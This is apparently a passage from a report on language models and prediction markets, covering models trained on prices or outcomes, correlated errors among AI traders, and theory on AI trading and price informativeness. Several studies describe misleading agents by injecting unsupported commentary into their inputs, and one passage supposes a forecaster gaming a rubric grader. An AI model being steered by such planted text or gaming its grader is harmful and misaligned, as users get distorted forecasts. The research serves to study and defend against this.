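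The scores also don't establish that the model's probabilities are generally more accurate than the market's, because they give failed and completed deals equal weight, although about 84% of deals close. On such a measure, always forecasting 84% scores about 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The measure therefore favors forecasts that lean toward failure, and the researchers had included extra copies of failed deals in the training data. This emphasis on failed deals makes sense for investors who lose far more on a failed deal than they gain on a completed one.

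The finished model's forecasts stayed fairly independent of the market, with a correlation of 0.36 with market-implied probabilities. A conventional statistical model that received the price as an input had a correlation of 0.75 and did poorly when an outcome priced as unlikely occurred. In this case, including a modest share of the price in the training labels tied the finished model less closely to the market than the price input tied the conventional model.

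### Training on outcomes alone

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model without market prices. They generated 5,120 training questions from news articles, showed the model only articles published before each question's cutoff date, and rewarded it based on what happened later. They also used GRPO, but without dividing by the variation in each group's scores.

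The training improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat a Qwen model about seven times its size, which scored 0.211. On 500 questions generated in the same way as the training set, its Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198.

This result contradicts the idea that outcomes are too noisy to learn from. The study used ten times as many questions as Levy's main experiment, a much larger model and a better version of the training formula, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. Turtel and colleagues didn't train a second model on prices or compare their model's forecasts with a market's. Training the same model on the same questions, once with prices and once with outcomes, would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done this.

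Outcome labels can also be unreliable. In this study, another language model read later news and decided whether each event had happened, so its mistakes went into the labels. A tampered thermometer reading would also end up in the labels. And once people act on a model's forecasts, the outcomes it trains on partly reflect its own influence, as with the hospital predictions described earlier. This couldn't happen in Turtel and colleagues' study because they trained on past events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need work.

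A third kind of label is a grade for the forecaster's reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) takes training questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, among other sources, but has a second language model grade each stretch of the forecaster's work against a rubric. In the first phase of training, the researchers kept well-formed examples whether or not the final forecast was correct. An inaccurate market price can't directly corrupt these grades, but a forecaster trained to earn high grades could learn to write reasoning that gets them without predicting events any better.

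### Misleading information around a price

A language model usually reads a price together with text, and the text can mislead it even when the price is right. Lee and Park (2026) studied AI agents that set prices for competing firms in simulated product markets in *Market Signal Injection*. They added commentary that nothing in the simulation supported, such as a remark that demand was weakening. The agents already had the information that determined demand, yet the commentary changed their prices, often by enough to reduce profits sharply. Rival firms reacted to those prices, so the effect spread to agents that had never seen the commentary. Neutral sentences had much less effect, and larger models weren't consistently harder to mislead.

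Removing the commentary before it reached the agent was the most effective protection. Limiting how far and how fast the agent could move its price helped, but large distortions remained. Lee and Park note that in a real market, where demand does change, removing commentary would also remove useful news. Their agents sold products and didn't read event prices, so the study is only indirect evidence about forecasting systems.

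Levy found a similar error by accident. One Polymarket question asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by July 11, 2025. The news summary wrongly stated that the market would have settled as Yes, and a trained model gave a probability of 100% while the contract was trading at 0.6 cents. Levy found that all the trained models consistently followed incorrect summaries. In this case the price would have been a good reason to doubt the text, so hiding prices from a model removes a safeguard as well as a source of error.

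Developers can also ask for caution in the prompt. Jia and colleagues instruct the language models in their market-analysis system to look for stale prices and one-sided trading, to mention volume and settlement caveats along with a probability, and to say when they lack evidence about the direction of a price. Such instructions take almost no effort to add, and the earnings-call study suggests that they can change how a model uses a price. But a model that follows them still needs order-book data to recognize a thin market.

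There appears to be no publicly documented case of a deployed AI system being misled by a manipulated event price. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the integrations described at the start of this report are recent, companies have little reason to publicize such an error, and a user may never find out that a probability in a chatbot's answer was distorted.

In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) tested whether chatbots took account of state law. They found that all the leading providers' chatbots gave users direct links to prediction markets on the Texas Senate race, although betting on elections is illegal in Texas. A similar test could check whether chatbots warn users when the odds they quote come from a market that a few hundred dollars could move.

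## Simulated markets in which AI models are the traders

A market price can improve a language model's forecast because it reflects what other people know. That advantage shrinks if the traders are also language models that have read the same news and earlier prices. No one seems to have measured this in real prediction markets, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### How much trading is automated

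Programs already do most of the trading on Polymarket, if trading frequency is a good guide. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, analyzed every wallet active since the start of 2025 and counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it traded or made at least 1,000 trades in total. These bots made up 5% of wallets and 75% of trading volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

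Both figures are rough. A thousand trades in 16 months is about two a day, which a keen person could make by hand, and one owner may run several wallets. Some of the volume is also fake. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports an estimate by Columbia University researchers that an average of 25% of Polymarket's activity over three years came from users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts. If that rate still held and bots did all of this trading, bots would account for about two thirds of the volume left after excluding it.

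Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that 11% of nearly 12,000 accounts made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks. Pew chose accounts from the latest trades on ten busy events, so its sample probably contains too many frequent traders. Kalshi doesn't release comparable data.

None of these figures shows how many traders use language models. Many bots may be simpler programs that adjust their offers by formula. Silverman and colleagues took their definition of a bot from Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor. He found that bots did better than other traders because they bought earlier and at better prices, not because they predicted outcomes more accurately. Even if bots do most of the trading in a market, much of its information could therefore still come from people.

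### Ten forecasters who share their mistakes

Averaging many forecasts works because independent errors partly cancel out. If ten forecasters are each typically off by 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 3 points.

Correlation measures how far two forecasters' errors move together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step. When every pair of forecasters has a correlation of *ρ*, *N* forecasters are worth

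*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters count for 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, and their average is typically off by 8 points. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*. A thousand would count for about 1.7.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in a simulated market. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Each question tested a common misconception and had one right and one wrong answer. The traders started with $100 each and took turns in random order for three rounds. The logarithmic market scoring rule set the prices. On its turn, a trader saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the price, it bet a share of its money equal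 to the difference. Gains and losses carried over through 50 questions.

The traders' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favored the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, and the paper reports accuracies of 68.0% and 70.4% for other runs of what appears to be the same market. The market wasn't clearly worse than one copy, but the other nine copies didn't make it better. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies didn't do better either.

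Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to direct preference optimization, a training step that uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred one. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. A developer would therefore still want the preference-trained model, but would gain less from running many copies of it.

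Copies of one model differ only in their random word choices, so any training that makes answers more consistent will tend to raise the correlation between their errors. Increasing the randomness lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Using models from four families helped more, giving a correlation of 0.40, at which ten traders count for about 2.2 independent ones. Telling ten copies of Llama to play different roles, such as a skeptic or a domain expert, worked nearly as well.

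The figure of 0.70 isn't an estimate for a real market on next month's interest rate, because the questions were about fixed facts, no news arrived, and the traders nearly always reported at least 90% confidence. Questions about common misconceptions probably also produce more shared errors than ordinary forecasting questions.

Even a lower correlation would weaken the safeguard described earlier of comparing the market price with a model's own forecast. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, but most of the models trading on it misread a report and push the price to 70 cents. A similar model checking the price might misread the report the same way, also estimate 70% and find nothing wrong. Blending the two forecasts wouldn't help either, because they agree.

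### Better analysis, fewer new facts

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) describes how information can be lost even if every trader's forecast improves. For example, one investor might visit a supplier and learn that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses an AI model to find a subtle pattern in published reports. Both can make money and move the price, but only the first adds a fact that wasn't already public.

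A forecaster who learns more from public records has less reason to rely on a private clue. In one of Shimao's examples, the weight on a private clue in the best forecast falls from 0.67 with no useful public observations to 0.52 with two and 0.24 with twelve.

The effect on trading is less obvious, because better analysis also makes investors more certain and therefore willing to make larger trades. In the model, an investor's response to a private clue is

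*β* / (*γ* × *v*),

where *β* is how much the clue changes the forecast, *v* is the remaining uncertainty about the payoff and *γ* is the investor's caution about risk. Better analysis lowers both *β* and *v*. Shimao proves that the fall in *β* matters more when a better tool first comes into use, provided that private clues concern the same thing that determines the payoff. In the main numerical example, *β* falls from 0.197 to 0.125 and *v* from 0.411 to 0.328. With *γ* at 0.9, the response falls from 0.53 to 0.42.

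In that example, 55% of investors get a tool that can analyze three earlier rounds of public data as well as the latest figures, while the other 45% can still analyze only the latest figures. All investors also have private clues and see the current price. Shimao measures how precisely the price reveals those clues by squaring the strength of the market's total response to them and dividing by the variance of unrelated trading. This precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when investors first use the tool, and to 2.07 once all investors have retrained their forecasting models, a 16% decline overall.

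The same price becomes more useful to people with weak tools, because it now contains some of the analysis they can't do themselves. An observer who can process only the latest public figures learns 36% more from the price than before, while an observer who can also process the earlier data learns 13% less. One more investor would also gain less than half as much as before from buying the better tool, since the price already reflects much of what the tool would find.

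If event markets behave the same way, the price of the port contract might come to summarize published weather and shipping data very well but reflect less of what a dockworker knows about a coming strike. That price would still be useful to a simple risk program, but less so to a forecasting system that already searches the news.

### Retraining on prices that models helped to set

Once the better tool changes prices, those prices become part of the data on which every investor's model trains next. Shimao calculated what happens when different groups retrain:

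| Situation | Precision |
|---|---|
| Before the better tool | 2.47 |
| Better tool in use, nobody retrains | 2.26 |
| Only investors with the better tool retrain | 2.27 |
| Only the other investors retrain | 1.99 |
| Everyone retrains | 2.07 |

The extra loss comes from investors who never adopted the better tool. They can now learn more about the public record from the price, so they trade less on their own clues. Retraining also reverses part of the gain for observers with weak tools. The information they get from the price rises from 0.36 to 0.54 units when the better tool comes into use, then falls to 0.48 after everyone retrains.

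These figures come from solving equations for an invented market, and different assumptions would give different numbers. Shimao tried 180 variations, and 147 met the conditions for a usable equilibrium. In all 147, advanced observers learned less from the price, limited observers learned more, and the value of an upgrade fell.

A separate simulation with trained neural networks gave similar but less certain results. When the upgrading group switched to larger networks, precision fell by about 7% at first and 8.5% after six rounds of retraining. The simulation had only three independent starting points, and the networks had not settled into a stable pattern. In another test of only the first use of a larger network, precision fell in four of six comparisons and rose in the other two.

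Shimao's investors use past prices as inputs but train their models to predict what the asset pays, so the actual payoffs correct the models' errors. Levy instead trained a model to match Polymarket prices. Training of this kind lacks that correction when similar models have helped set the prices.

Suppose a price is the average of traders' probability estimates, weighted by their money. AI models hold 75% of the money and overestimate a type of event by 10 percentage points, while the other traders are right. The price is then 7.5 points too high. If developers retrain the models to match that price, the next price is 5.6 points too high, and after a second retraining the error is 4.2 points. If the models held only 25% of the money, the error would fall from 2.5 points to 0.6 after one retraining, and if they held all of it, the error would stay at 10 points.

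### Two tests on real companies

Shimao also tested parts of the theory on real financial data. In one test, two statistical models predicted how far companies' quarterly earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts, using 58,807 observations from 2018 to 2025. The simple model used a few accounting and market figures, while the richer one used a longer history and could find more complex patterns. Adding the current share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%, though the richer model's improvement could have been due to chance.

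This supports the idea that a price is more useful to someone with weaker tools, although both gains were small. It doesn't show that AI trading makes prices reveal fewer new facts, because the data don't include investors' private information or how many investors used AI.

The other test gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol anonymous financial data for 50 cases, each covering one company in one quarter. Each model also received a fictional research note predicting either unusually good or unusually bad earnings. When the data included past share returns, a one-point change in the note's prediction moved GPT-5.2's forecast by 0.75 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.71. Without the returns, the figures were 0.71 and 0.68.

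The newer model did rely on the note slightly less. But both models relied on it more when given the extra public data, whereas the theory predicts that useful public data would make them rely on it less. The returns may not have been useful, since adding them to a statistical forecast of the same 50 cases made it slightly worse. In an earlier check on 20 other cases, most of the difference between the models remained when another company's returns replaced the company's own. I think this test is weak evidence for the theory.

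### When shared reasoning helps and when it misleads

Traders who think alike can make a price more accurate if their shared view is correct. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in one asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The language models saw a noisy estimate of the true value, while the other traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced the random traders, the price moved steadily closer to the true value. When all the traders were language models, the price differed from the true value by an average of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

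The result reversed when the researchers gave every trader the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the estimate overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30% and told traders to use a lower figure. With only language models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Only 42% to 68% of the models' orders, depending on the model, pushed the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the commentary was mixed and generic.

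The reversal therefore required similar traders to all read the same false claim, and that claim had to give them a reason to distrust their best evidence. Lee and Park's pricing agents made similar mistakes after reading unsupported comments about demand. In a real market, a fake poll could mislead many models at once in this way, especially if they all searched the same few sites.

These results are compatible with Shimao's. Ross and colleagues gave the language models a good estimate of the asset's value, so the models didn't have to discover anything. Their trades put this shared information into the price, a process that also improves in Shimao's model. Random traders are also a weak baseline, because a real crowd includes people who know things the models don't.

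In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. These remainders were more strongly correlated among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made the models. Averaging even a large number of such models would leave about half of one model's variance, the same as averaging two independent models. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the result is weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would provide.

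Begin and colleagues found that using different model families reduces shared errors, but they compared different models with copies of the same one. Ross and colleagues compared only different models, so the two findings can both be true. Replacing some copies with another model probably reduces shared errors, and it may not matter much whether that model comes from another company.

### Following the trend

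In some markets, traders' forecasts also push the price toward what they predict. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave 15 language models a well-known laboratory experiment for human traders. Six traders predicted the price of an asset for 50 rounds and earned more when they were accurate. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. The price in each round was

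(average prediction + 3) / 1.05.

If all six traders predict 200, the price is about 193, so their forecast looks nearly right even though it is more than three times the asset's value of 60. The traders did not know the formula that sets the price, but they had enough information to work out the asset's value.

Some models kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles like those in human markets. When Saxena and colleagues mixed different models, repeated runs of the same market ranged from stable prices to several bubbles. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the traders were models that produced bubbles on their own. Advanced models that had based their forecasts on the asset's value began to follow the trend when they traded with trend-followers. This sometimes earned them more money but could also make prices more volatile.

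Earlier evidence was more reassuring. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that prices in markets of language models mostly stayed much closer to the asset's value than prices in human markets did, and that the models' strategies varied less. The study also included three markets that each mixed six models. Prices stayed near the asset's value in two of them, and the third formed a bubble, though a smaller one than is typical of human traders. Three markets are too few to show how often mixed markets would form bubbles.

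Event contracts are capped at $1 and eventually settle, which limits this kind of bubble, but trend-following could still distort a price for months. The danger is greater when the price also affects the outcome, as it does under the lender's credit rule.

### What the simulations leave out

The most important thing these simulations leave out is people with their own money and information. In a real market, anyone who notices that many models have made the same mistake can profit by betting against them. Nobody in these simulations could make such a profit by checking a claim with an outside source. The simulations may therefore exaggerate how long a shared mistake would last in a busy market, but they could be more realistic for a thin market, where few people trade.

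Real news is also less uniform than the information in these experiments. Trading firms use different sources, instructions and models, and they have a reason to, because a firm gains no advantage by finding only what everyone else finds. Shimao assumes that the quality of investors' private clues stays the same. If AI makes it cheap to analyze public records, firms might spend more on finding new facts, and AI agents could do some of that work by calling suppliers or studying satellite images. This would offset some of the loss in the model, though nobody has measured how much.

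Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges monitor how many independent forecasters their traders are equivalent to, and consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use. Researchers could try to estimate this number from Polymarket's public trading records, but the records don't show who owns a wallet or which model, if any, chose its trades. Ten wallets that make the same mistakes could therefore belong to ten firms using one model or to a single person.
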